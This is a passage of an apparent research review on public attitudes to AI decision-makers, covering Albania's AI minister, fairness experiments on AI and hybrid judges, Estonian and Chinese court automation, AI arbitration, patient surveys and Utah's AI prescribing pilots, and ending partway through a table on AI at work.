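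In 2025, Albanian opposition politicians protested in parliament against the appointment of the AI minister Diella and called it unconstitutional. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions and whether the country is building a surveillance state without oversight. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* mentions a lawsuit alleging that Diella's makers used an Albanian actress's likeness without her consent.

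These reactions come from politicians, journalists and a litigant, so they are a poor guide to what most Albanians think. Opponents of Rama had reasons to attack Diella whatever they thought of AI, and people who were pleased with the chatbot's help getting a document had little reason to write about it. Even a poll on trust in AI in general would not show whether Albanians want AI to award contracts.

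A survey experiment in Albania could separate distrust of officials from distrust of the state that runs the machine. Each respondent would read one of three randomly assigned accounts of a road contract, in which a ministry official, an AI system run by the ministry, or the same system run by an independent foreign auditor will choose the winner. If perceived corruption makes people accept machines regardless of who runs them, both AI versions should gain support among respondents who consider officials corrupt. If control of the machine matters more, only the auditor's version should gain support among them.

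## Courts and AI judges

Unlike an official who awards a road contract, a judge usually has to face the person who loses, and courts depend on losers accepting the verdict. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) draws on decades of psychological research suggesting that people obey the law partly because they see its procedures as fair. A procedure seems fair when people can put their case, which psychologists call voice, and when the decision comes with a justification they can understand. If people think machines can offer neither, replacing judges with them could make people less likely to obey the law, even if the machines' verdicts were more accurate.

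Dong and colleagues' survey showed widespread fear of AI judges but did not describe a trial, so its results cannot show what people object to. Researchers can find out with experiments that vary one feature of a trial at a time.

### The human-AI fairness gap

The human-AI fairness gap is the difference in how fair people consider the same decision when a human makes it and when a machine does. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured it in two online experiments, with samples of Americans that matched the US population on age, gender, race and politics. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one of three stories about a man who loses his case. In one, an arbitrator (a private judge who settles disputes outside the courts) refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In another, a court denies him bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he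 gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter, 15 years, after a bank teller he was robbing died of a heart attack.

The researchers randomly varied three features of each story:

- The decision-maker was either an experienced human or a machine-learning algorithm. The stories credited both with very high accuracy.
- John either had a hearing or did not. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.
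- The reasoning was either interpretable or not. In the interpretable version, it followed a flowchart, so John could see how much each factor had counted. In the other, the process was too complex to explain in simple terms.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair, and the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, and found a gap of 0.58. The published standard errors imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 to 2 points, so the gaps were between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation. People clearly saw the algorithm as less fair, but the difference was modest.

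The type of case affected ratings more than the type of judge. Participants gave an average rating of 3.6 to the human arbitrator in the camera dispute, 4.4 to the algorithm that imposed 15 years in prison, and 5.0 to the human judge who imposed the same sentence. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. This order fits earlier evidence that people are more likely to prefer a human when the stakes are higher, but the differences between the three gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

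### Hearings, reasons and accuracy

A hearing raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points in both experiments, and so did interpretable reasoning. Both also raised ratings of the algorithm, so participants saw some value in a hearing before a machine. Chen and colleagues (2022) therefore propose "algorithmic offsetting", in which a court that uses a machine compensates by giving people procedures they would not otherwise get.

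The table gives approximate average ratings in the second experiment, calculated from the published effects on the assumption that a hearing and interpretable reasoning raise the rating independently.

| Procedure | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing, reasoning not interpretable | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Hearing only | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Interpretable reasoning only | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Both | 5.1 | 4.4 |

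An AI judge that holds a hearing and gives clear reasons scores about the same as a human judge who does neither. Hearings before a machine are cheap to provide, so this approach could make up for the AI judge's lower score where people currently get a brief decision on paper. But where courts already hold hearings and give clear reasons, an AI judge that did the same would still score about 0.7 points lower than a human judge.

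A hearing may also help a human judge more than it helps an algorithm. The benefit for the algorithm was 0.34 points smaller in the first experiment and 0.13 points smaller in the second. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that there was none. The average of the two, weighted toward the larger experiment, is 0.17 points, with a margin of error of about the same size, so the data are also consistent with a hearing before a machine being worth somewhat less. The measured value of any hearing is probably slightly too low, because about a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether John had had one.

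Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that sufficiently individualised reasons improved the perceived fairness of automated public decisions more than that of human ones, largely closing the gap between them. In the American experiments, interpretable reasoning did not help the AI judge more than the human one. But the treatments differed, since a flowchart lets a person work out how a system decides, while individualised reasons explain the decision in that person's own case.

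Why did the gap exist at all? In the second experiment, participants also rated how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, how well it understood John, and whether he would have felt able to voice his arguments. The researchers used these answers to estimate how much of the gap each belief accounts for:

- Accuracy: 29 percent
- Thoroughness: 27 percent
- Understanding of John's perspective: 12 percent
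- Voice: 2 percent

Participants thus seem to have doubted the algorithm's competence more than its humanity, although the story described both decision-makers as highly accurate. If so, a convincing public record of accurate verdicts might shrink the gap. But the researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs. Someone may rate an AI judge as less accurate because they find it distasteful, in which case the low rating would be a result of the distaste rather than its cause. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates rest on strong assumptions they cannot verify.

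Even if the gap in perceived fairness closed completely, some objections to AI judges would remain. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedures show respect by treating people as having their own point of view on how the law applies to them. On this view, a hearing before a machine that processes words without understanding them lacks something essential, however fair it seems to an onlooker. The law professor Eugene Volokh, by contrast, asks only whether AI judges are at least as fair as human ones. Ratings of perceived fairness cannot settle this disagreement, because people can rate an unfair procedure highly.

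### A human who barely looks

Courts that use algorithms usually keep a human judge, so how people see hybrid decisions matters more in practice than how they see fully automated ones. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final authority. The researchers also varied how closely the human looked at the case.

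Participants again saw the algorithm alone as less fair than the human judge. The hybrid procedure, which included review by a judge, eliminated the gap even when that review was brief.

The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. The Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) summarized an earlier version based on more than 4,800 observations, in which the initial gap was also smaller among Black participants than among White ones. One possible explanation is that people who expect human judges to be biased see less harm in replacing them and less benefit in having one check the algorithm, but neither summary reports a test of this.

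Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found the same pattern in an online experiment with 264 people, who rated AI judges as less fair than human judges and hybrid decisions as about as fair as human ones. If the groups were equal, each had only about 88 people, too few to rule out a modest difference between hybrid and human decisions. An earlier review of the field, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), mentions research in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones. The evidence that oversight closes the gap completely therefore comes mainly from the two large experiments of 2026.

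Although their result is partly good news for hybrid courts, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Suppose an algorithm recommends the wrong sentence in 100 of 1,000 cases. A judge who studies every file might correct 60 of these errors, leaving 40, while one who spends a minute on each file might correct 5, leaving 95. If the public reacts as the participants did, it will consider both courts equally fair, and the hurried court will face no public pressure to improve.

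Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in decisions about pretrial detention, sentencing and parole. They found that algorithmic risk scores had at most modest effects on real judges' decisions, and that judges often overrode them. This offers some reassurance about the tools courts have used so far, but less about systems that draft entire judgments, because a judge can disregard a risk score without effort, whereas disagreeing with a draft means rewriting it.

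### Evidence from Japan, Switzerland and Germany

Japan tries serious crimes before panels on which citizens and professional judges decide the verdict and sentence together. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked Japanese adults to imagine sitting on such a panel, with 1,735 participants in the first experiment and 1,731 in the second. In the first, run in December 2023, participants read about a woman who had strangled her sleeping husband. Half read that he had regularly beaten her, and the others that he was chronically ill and she was fed up with him. The second experiment was about the killing of a mother with terminal cancer.

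In two experiments, an experienced judge and an AI trained on case law always gave opposite recommendations, one for prison and the other for a suspended sentence. Participants chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). The researchers expected people to side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, such as domestic violence, because these seem to call for human understanding. Mitigating circumstances made suspended sentences more common, but participants did not follow the judge more than the AI in either experiment.

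This does not necessarily mean that they valued the two recommendations equally. Because the judge and the AI always disagreed, participants who ignored both would have produced the same result. A group that received no recommendation would have shown how much either one mattered. The AI only gave advice, so the experiment did not test whether Japanese people would accept an AI judge.

Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, tested full automation among 793 students in Zurich and Lucerne between 2021 and 2023. In the scenario, an AI decided whether to convict someone of an assault that had caused minor injuries. Schenk varied whether the AI always reached the same decision on the same facts and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. Most students rated how right it was to let the AI decide in all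 four combinations, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Consistency raised acceptance by 0.26 points and empathy by 0.45. Empathy mattered more to students who placed a high value on relationships with other people. Schenk compared AI systems only with each other, so his results show which AI judge students would mind least, but not how much they would mind having one instead of a human. Seeing all four versions may also have drawn students' attention to the differences. His results therefore need not conflict with the American experiments, in which doubts about understanding explained only 12 percent of the gap. Watamura and colleagues cite a similar result from their own earlier experiment, in which participants trusted a robot judge that showed empathy for the defendant as much as they trusted a human judge.

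In *Inequality threat increases laypeople's, but not judges', acceptance of algorithmic decision making*, Ludwig, Heineck and colleagues (2024) compared 298 members of the public in Germany with 267 judges at regional courts in Bavaria. They expected people to accept algorithms more readily when they felt threatened by the prospect of unequal verdicts. This threat raised the public's acceptance of algorithms in court by 0.24 standard deviations, although the margin of error runs from almost nothing (0.01) to 0.47. It had no such effect on judges. The result modestly supports the idea, familiar from research on corruption, that people accept machines more readily when they doubt human decision-makers.

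Judges' attitudes to algorithmic decisions were 0.71 standard deviations more negative than the public's. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average judge is more negative than about three quarters of the public. Judges may know more about what can go wrong, but they are also comparing an algorithm with their own judgment, and people in earlier experiments also favoured their own judgment in that comparison. Judges' views matter because a hybrid system depends on what they do with its recommendations.

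### Comparing the countries

These studies cannot be used to rank countries because they measured different things. American participants rated the fairness of a procedure, Japanese participants chose a sentence, Swiss students judged whether an AI should be allowed to convict, and Germans reported their attitudes to algorithms in court. Only the American experiments and that of Demir and colleagues measured the human-AI fairness gap. The Japanese experiment's finding of no preference for the human therefore does not show that Japanese people are more open to AI judges than Americans.

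Even experiments with the same rating scale would be hard to compare if they used different stories. In the American data, switching from the camera dispute to bail or sentencing raised the human judge's rating by 1.0 to 1.4 points, at least twice the fairness gap. A Swiss assault case and an American drugs case could therefore produce different ratings even if the two publics had the same views. The samples also differ, as Schenk surveyed students and Watamura and colleagues used a broad national panel.

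Comparing the direction of the effect within each experiment is safer. Clear procedures made an AI judge more acceptable in the United States, and consistent decisions did so in Switzerland, but neither experiment shows how large its effect would be in the other country.

Even single-country studies conflict on whether people prefer decisions by machines or by humans. Watamura and colleagues describe an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. They also describe an experiment by Yalcin and colleagues in which participants imagining a divorce trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. The first experiment measured usefulness and the second measured trust, and a decision about a marriage differs from one about whether to open a case. The 2021 review of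 fairness perceptions reports that people saw algorithms as fairer than humans in high-impact health and justice decisions, but found no significant difference overall across media, health and judicial contexts.

A proper comparison would use the same story, translated and adapted to local law, and assign people in each country at random to a human, an AI or a hybrid court. Researchers would compare countries by the gap between ratings of the human and AI judges, not by the raw ratings. If ratings vary as much as in the second American experiment, detecting a difference of 0.5 points between two countries' gaps would take about 800 people in each country across the human and AI groups. That would be enough to distinguish a country with a gap like the American one from a country with none. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 5,000. These figures assume an 80 percent chance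 of detecting a difference that exists.

### China's smart courts

China has made AI in its courts a national priority. Its "smart courts" include systems that find similar past cases and, according to Chen and colleagues (2022), help judges by formulating judgments based on earlier decisions. The aim is consistency, since a judge who sees how colleagues decided similar cases is less likely to depart from those decisions unknowingly.

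In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes, and allows AI output to serve only as a reference. Formally, then, China's courts are closer to the hybrid court in the 2026 experiments than to a robot court. But the rule does not determine how closely judges check AI drafts, and a judge with a heavy caseload has good reason to accept a plausible one. Similar pressures exist in any court that adopts drafting tools.

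Dong and colleagues found comparatively low fear of AI in China, but they did not ask about similar-case systems, so their finding does not show what Chinese litigants think of the courts they use.

### Estonia's "robot judge"

In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing an AI judge for small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story, including that the justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, to build it. According to that account, the system would analyse legal documents and reach a decision, which a human judge could revise.

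In a statement of 16 February 2022, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition" for one. An article by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia published that autumn still described Estonia as building a system to decide claims below €7,000.

Estonia's actual court automation is more modest but has legal force. The Ministry of Justice described a plan to automate the order for payment procedure, a simplified way for creditors to claim money that accounted for about half of all civil cases. One department of one courthouse handles the procedure. At the time, software already generated and sent the documents, while court officials ran the proceedings. A debtor can end the simplified procedure by objecting to the claim.

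The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes the country's payment order procedure as of March 2026. The procedure covers claims of up to €8,000. Algorithms prepare the orders from information the parties supply, and the orders are enforceable like judgments. Humans still determine whether the court has jurisdiction and make sure the documents reach the debtor. The official description tells the parties that their case is in an expedited procedure, but does not expressly mention that the initial decision is produced semi-automatically.

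This is much closer to full automation than China's similar-case systems, but it has attracted far less attention than the imaginary robot judge. The system issues an order without weighing evidence or assessing witnesses. The order stands unless the debtor contests it, so a debtor who overlooks the letter loses the chance to argue. The experiments on AI judges did not test this kind of case. All three American stories involved a dispute that John wanted to argue. People may well be comfortable with an automated order for an unpaid phone bill and still reject an AI judge in a contested case.

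Under their development plan for 2024 to 2030, Estonia's courts are to introduce AI first for tasks such as translation and transcription, and later for managing simpler procedures, analysing evidence and drafting decisions in standardised cases. Judges keep final responsibility. In 2020 Villu Kõve, the chief justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, did not rule out that AI might one day fully resolve standard matters that involve no discretion, with humans involved only if someone disputes or appeals the result.

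### Binding arbitration with an AI arbitrator

Private arbitration has gone further in letting AI draft decisions in contested cases. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes that rest on documents alone, provided both parties opt in (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first tool that a major arbitration institution had deployed to generate awards, and reported that the association had trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

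In this procedure, the parties submit their documents, and the AI summarises each side's case. The parties check the summary and correct it if necessary. The AI then drafts a recommended award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if needed and issues as the final, binding decision. The American Arbitration Association (2025) says that the AI does not decide cases on its own, and that the procedure cuts costs by more than 35 percent and time by 20 to 25 percent.

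Letting parties check the summary is a kind of algorithmic offsetting. It gives them some assurance that the decision-maker has understood their arguments, which matters because doubts about thoroughness explained over a quarter of the fairness gap in the bail experiment. Companies that dislike AI arbitration can also keep a conventional arbitrator, which removes part of the problem. Criminal defendants have no such choice, so the companies' consent is poor evidence of whether people would accept AI in criminal trials.

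In September 2026, the American Arbitration Association reported in *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. The association sells AI arbitration, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and lawyers who already trusted AI were probably the first to use it.

In 2026 a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* described the ruling as apparently novel. The ruling raises the questions of how much reliance is too much and how anyone could detect it when the award contains no obvious errors such as invented citations. If an arbitrator signs an AI's draft unchanged, the award looks the same whether the arbitrator checked every line or none.

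## Medical diagnosis and treatment

Like the arbitrators, doctors who use AI sign off on its suggestions, and patients want them to. In the largest international survey of hospital patients, most welcomed AI as an aid and very few would let it make the decision.

### Patients at 74 hospitals

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Hospital staff handed out the questionnaire or displayed it in places such as waiting rooms, and any adult patient could choose to fill it in. This convenience sample may not represent a hospital's patients, let alone a country's. Just over half the responses came from radiology departments, whose patients tend to be in stable condition. Patients also had to complete the form without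 help, which probably excluded many of the sickest.

Approval fell as the AI's role grew. About 68 percent rated AI positively for giving doctors a second opinion, 59 percent for analysing X-rays and 55 percent for diagnosing cancer. Forty-three percent would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. The researchers also asked patients who should make a diagnosis if AI were about as accurate as doctors.

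| Who makes the diagnosis | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| Doctors and AI together, doctors decide | 72.9% |
| Doctors and AI together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Doctors and AI together, AI decides | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

Only 7 percent chose to have the AI decide, although 43 percent would trust an AI with a vital decision. These answers are compatible because the trust question did not mention a doctor, while the choice included doctors who were as accurate as the AI. That year, 45 percent of internet users in 35 countries said they would let an AI doctor diagnose them, but that question did not offer a human alternative either.

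Higher stakes reduced acceptance here too. Eighty-nine percent of respondents accepted AI for at least minor illnesses such as a cold, 61 percent also for moderately severe ones such as appendicitis, and 34 percent also for severe ones such as cancer. Seventy percent preferred an AI whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not. The question did not specify the difference in accuracy, and some might answer differently if the clearer system missed one more tumour in ten instead of one more in a thousand.

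### Health and knowledge of AI

Among patients who rated their health as very poor, 56 percent had negative views of AI in medicine, compared with 7 percent of those in very good health. Patients in very poor health were also about half as likely to trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision (26 percent compared with 50 percent).

Busch and colleagues suggest that people become more cautious as AI becomes more likely to affect their own care. They add that chronic illness can bring depression and more bad experiences with hospitals, either of which could reduce trust in anything new. Careless answers may also exaggerate the contrast, because only 203 patients reported very poor health, and anyone who ticked the lowest option throughout the form would count as both very ill and extremely hostile to AI. But views of AI were steadily more favorable at each higher level of health, and a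 few careless forms at the bottom of the scale cannot explain that pattern.

By contrast, people who knew more about AI viewed its use in medicine more favorably. Eighty-three percent of self-described experts were positive about it, compared with 38 percent of people who had never heard of AI. The article also reports that 91 percent of experts would trust AI with a vital decision, compared with 36 percent of people without any knowledge of AI. The 91 percent is probably a mistake, because in the researchers' statistical model the experts' odds of giving a more trusting answer are only about twice as high, and doubling the odds would raise 36 percent to about 54 percent. As with AI training in the 47-country survey, knowledge may increase trust, and trust may also lead people to learn about AI.

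### Country or degree of delegation

The table groups the answers by continent, using the published counts. The patients not counted in the last two columns wanted doctors and AI to have equal authority.

| Region | Patients | Positive about AI as a second opinion | Would trust AI with a vital decision | AI should decide | Doctors should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5,764 | 72% | 36% | 5% | 84% |
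| Asia | 3,473 | 59% | 55% | 10% | 73% |
| North America | 2,284 | 76% | 45% | 7% | 79% |
| South America | 1,336 | 66% | 39% | 7% | 81% |
| Africa | 728 | 58% | 42% | 8% | 76% |
| Australia | 221 | 69% | 37% | 5% | 85% |

Whether patients in Asia or Europe are more accepting of AI depends on its role. Patients in Asia were less enthusiastic than those in Europe about AI as a second opinion, but more of them would trust it with a vital decision. Regional differences in how readily people agree with survey statements may have contributed, because the question about vital decisions asked for agreement with a statement. When patients had to choose who decides, those in Asia were still more open to AI than those in Europe, but by only 5 percentage points, and almost three quarters of patients in Asia wanted doctors to decide.

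Busch and colleagues warn against comparing countries, because the hospitals differed too much. Differences between hospitals accounted for about 22 percent of the variation that their model left unexplained. Nationality cannot account for more than that, since differences between hospitals include differences between countries. The true share is probably much lower, because the hospitals also recruited different kinds of patients. The median age was 33 among African patients and 55 among European patients, and 55 percent of the African patients had a university degree, compared with 36 percent of the European patients. Continent alone accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in whether people would trust AI with a vital decision.

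The AI's role matters far more. Within each region, the share who welcomed a second opinion from AI was 49 to 69 percentage points higher than the share who wanted AI to decide. These gaps somewhat exaggerate how much the role matters, because patients could approve of a second opinion without giving up anything, while the other question made them pick one of five arrangements.

A smaller study avoids this problem by using the same five-point scale throughout. Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, surveyed 470 heart patients between April and December 2025, almost all of them in Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The questions were about implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart when its rhythm becomes life-threatening. After a heart attack, doctors choose who gets one mainly by how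 weakly the heart pumps. Only a minority of recipients ever get a shock they need, and many sudden deaths occur among people who do not qualify. Software that estimates each patient's risk could improve the choice.

Participants watched short videos about personalised risk prediction and about AI, then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average rating | Germany | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
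|---|---|---|---|
| Risk prediction is useful and should support decisions | 4.33 | 4.11 | 4.10 |
| AI is useful and should support decisions | 4.08 | 3.79 | 3.76 |
| Algorithms should make or determine the decision | 2.63 | 2.84 | 2.56 |
| I want to take part in the decision | 4.58 | 4.32 | 4.50 |

The widest gap between countries in this table is 0.32 points, between German and British support for AI as an aid. Support for delegation was lower than support for AI as an aid by 0.95 points in the Netherlands, 1.20 in the United Kingdom and 1.45 in Germany. The degree of delegation therefore made roughly three times as much difference as the country, or more. Support for delegation did not differ significantly between the three countries. Resistance to full automation may be stronger than these ratings suggest, because two of the four statements about delegation still had doctors making the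 decision, based on the software.

However, three wealthy countries in north-western Europe cannot represent the range of opinion worldwide. Lindinger and colleagues also recruited through patient associations and Facebook groups, which attract people who take an active interest in their treatment and may be unusually keen to have a say in it.

### Do patients think AI ignores what is unique about them?

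*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge, offers the best-known explanation for resistance to medical AI, which they called uniqueness neglect. People see their own case as different from everyone else's and expect a machine to treat them like an average patient. In the experiments, people who considered themselves more unusual resisted more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when somebody else was the patient, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

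The idea fits some of the newer evidence. The heart patients were much more willing to leave the decision about a defibrillator to "personalised risk prediction" (3.13) than to "AI" (2.18), although a risk prediction model can itself be an AI system. Lindinger and colleagues suggest that patients may have linked risk prediction more closely to individual care. But the word "personalised" may not be the cause, because patients may also associate "AI" with a loss of human control, and the questions about risk prediction always came first. The meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues gives broader support. It found that people preferred AI only where they saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual.

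*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that is harder to reconcile with the 2019 results. In June 2024, the researchers asked 1,762 Americans to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who had average experience. One group read nothing about AI. The other three read that the doctor used AI such as ChatGPT not at all, moderately or extensively to evaluate symptoms and decide on treatment. Participants then rated how likely they were to seek the doctor's help, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

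| What participants read | Average intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| Doctor does not use AI | 0.63 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.50 |
| Doctor uses AI moderately | 0.34 |
| Doctor uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

On average, a doctor's use of AI lowered people's intention to seek help by about a quarter of the scale, or one step on the original five-point question. Trust in the doctor, both as a person and as a professional, also fell. The effect was similar across age, gender, education and party, but smaller among people who often used AI themselves. Even moderate use of AI by a doctor put people off, although the 2019 experiments implied that the resistance would disappear if the doctor kept the final say.

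Uniqueness neglect can therefore be only part of the explanation. Chen and Cui did not measure whether participants expected the AI to ignore their individual circumstances. Some may instead have concluded that a doctor who consults ChatGPT is lazy or unsure. A stronger test would vary whether the doctor's AI is described as comparing the patient with similar cases or as applying the same rule to everybody, and see whether the penalty changes.

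The experiment also seems to contradict the hospital survey, in which 71 percent of patients preferred facilities that use AI. The two studies described the use of AI differently, and a clinic with diagnostic software may seem modern, while a doctor who asks a chatbot may seem to be taking a shortcut. Attitudes may also have changed between the studies, as Keno Bressem, a senior author of the hospital survey, acknowledges in the announcement by Hellmich (2025). His consortium is repeating the survey with the same questionnaire.

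### AI that acts without a clinician's decision

For years, regulators have allowed a few devices to make narrow diagnoses on their own. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Its result indicates whether the clinic should refer the patient to a specialist, and no clinician has to interpret the image. The authorisation covers only this use, in one group of patients, and leaves treatment to a doctor.

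American state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily exempt companies from such rules. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions through a chatbot under a 12-month agreement published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026).

The chatbot can renew a licensed professional's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle addictive drugs. The 191 permitted drugs include psychiatric medication and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system must pass a case to a doctor when a patient reports worrying symptoms or when drugs might interact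 (Medical Economics, 2026).

The programme started with hybrid decisions, although news coverage often describes the system as autonomous. In the first phase, a clinician had to authorise every request. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that this was still the case in July 2026, but that the company expected to switch to full automation soon.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the reviewing clinicians mostly agreed with the AI in five months of data. This agreement is limited evidence that the AI was right, because a clinician who has already seen a recommendation may simply go along with it. About three months into the programme, Utah's AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it lacked robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found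 potential weaknesses, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

Doctors objected to the programme. The head of Utah's medical licensing board told Perrone that he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. Eleven of the board's 14 members wanted the programme halted and signed a letter of concern, which the state answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A separate board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme. The FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

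In October 2026, Utah went further and allowed the company Nolla Health to let an AI issue first prescriptions for acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two doctors review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient.
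- For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
- After that, a doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated.

The second stage is full automation, since the patient can start treatment before any doctor has looked at the case. To move on, the company needs the state's written approval, 95 percent agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. The last condition can be met even if the treatment sometimes causes serious harm. If none of 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and if none of 500 does, it could be as high as 0.6 percent. A pilot of a few hundred people can therefore detect a common danger but miss a rare one, which would matter more if millions of people used the acne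 cream.

Utah approved two more pilots at about the same time, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

### Chatbots, access to doctors and public approval

Far more people use AI for medical advice without approval from a doctor or official. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. They need no permission because the chatbot only gives advice. But someone who stays home because a chatbot's answer described their chest pain as harmless has, in effect, used it in place of a triage nurse, and a clinician may never learn of the decision.

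Public approval does not explain well where AI has gained medical authority. Dong and colleagues found that Americans were among the people most afraid of AI, and Chen and Cui found that Americans avoided doctors who used it, yet an American state was willing to let AI prescribe. Heavy use of chatbots also does not mean that people prefer them to doctors. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 surveys, family doctors were among the few sources people trusted more than chatbots.

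Difficulty in seeing a doctor fits the evidence better. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* named provider capacity and lower costs among the state's aims. Medical Economics quotes the example of a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills and cannot get an appointment for three weeks. Nolla Health, which charges from $4.99 a month, says it wants to close an "access gap" by sparing patients the wait for a dermatologist and the cost of a visit. The company is selling a product and the state is promoting its policy, but their arguments are about cost and waiting times and do not depend on patients preferring a machine.

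A shortage of doctors cannot explain why this happened in Utah, since many poorer countries have far fewer doctors per person. Utah also had an office with the legal power to waive the rules and companies ready to apply. Where no such office exists, people who cannot get an appointment can ask a chatbot but cannot get a prescription from it.

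## Hiring and management

People are warier of AI in human resources than in most other fields. Respondents in the 47-country survey trusted AI least in human resources. In *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), human resources had the lowest approval of ten sectors, with 47.3 percent in favor, 21.2 percent against and the rest on neither side. Yet employers usually need nobody's permission to sort job applications with software, whereas Doctronic needed an exemption from the state of Utah before its chatbot could renew prescriptions. An applicant who objects to the software can do little except withdraw.

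However, human resources work ranges from scheduling shifts to dismissing staff, and the 20-country survey of fear also treated "manager" as a single job. Asking about each task separately shows more clearly what people object to.

### Eight uses of AI at work in the EU

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), part of its long-running Eurobarometer series, is based on face-to-face interviews with 26,415 residents of the 27 EU countries, with or without jobs, in April and May 2024. Interviewing in person meant the survey could also reach people whom online panels miss. Respondents said how positively or negatively they saw the use of "digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence" for eight purposes.

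| Use at work | Positive | Negative | Lowest and highest positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving workers' safety and security | 67% | 25% | Romania 50%, Finland 85% |
| Allocating tasks and managing schedules | 49% | 44% | France 35%, Malta 73% |
| Collecting, processing and storing workers' data | 44% | 49% | France 24%, Malta 67% |
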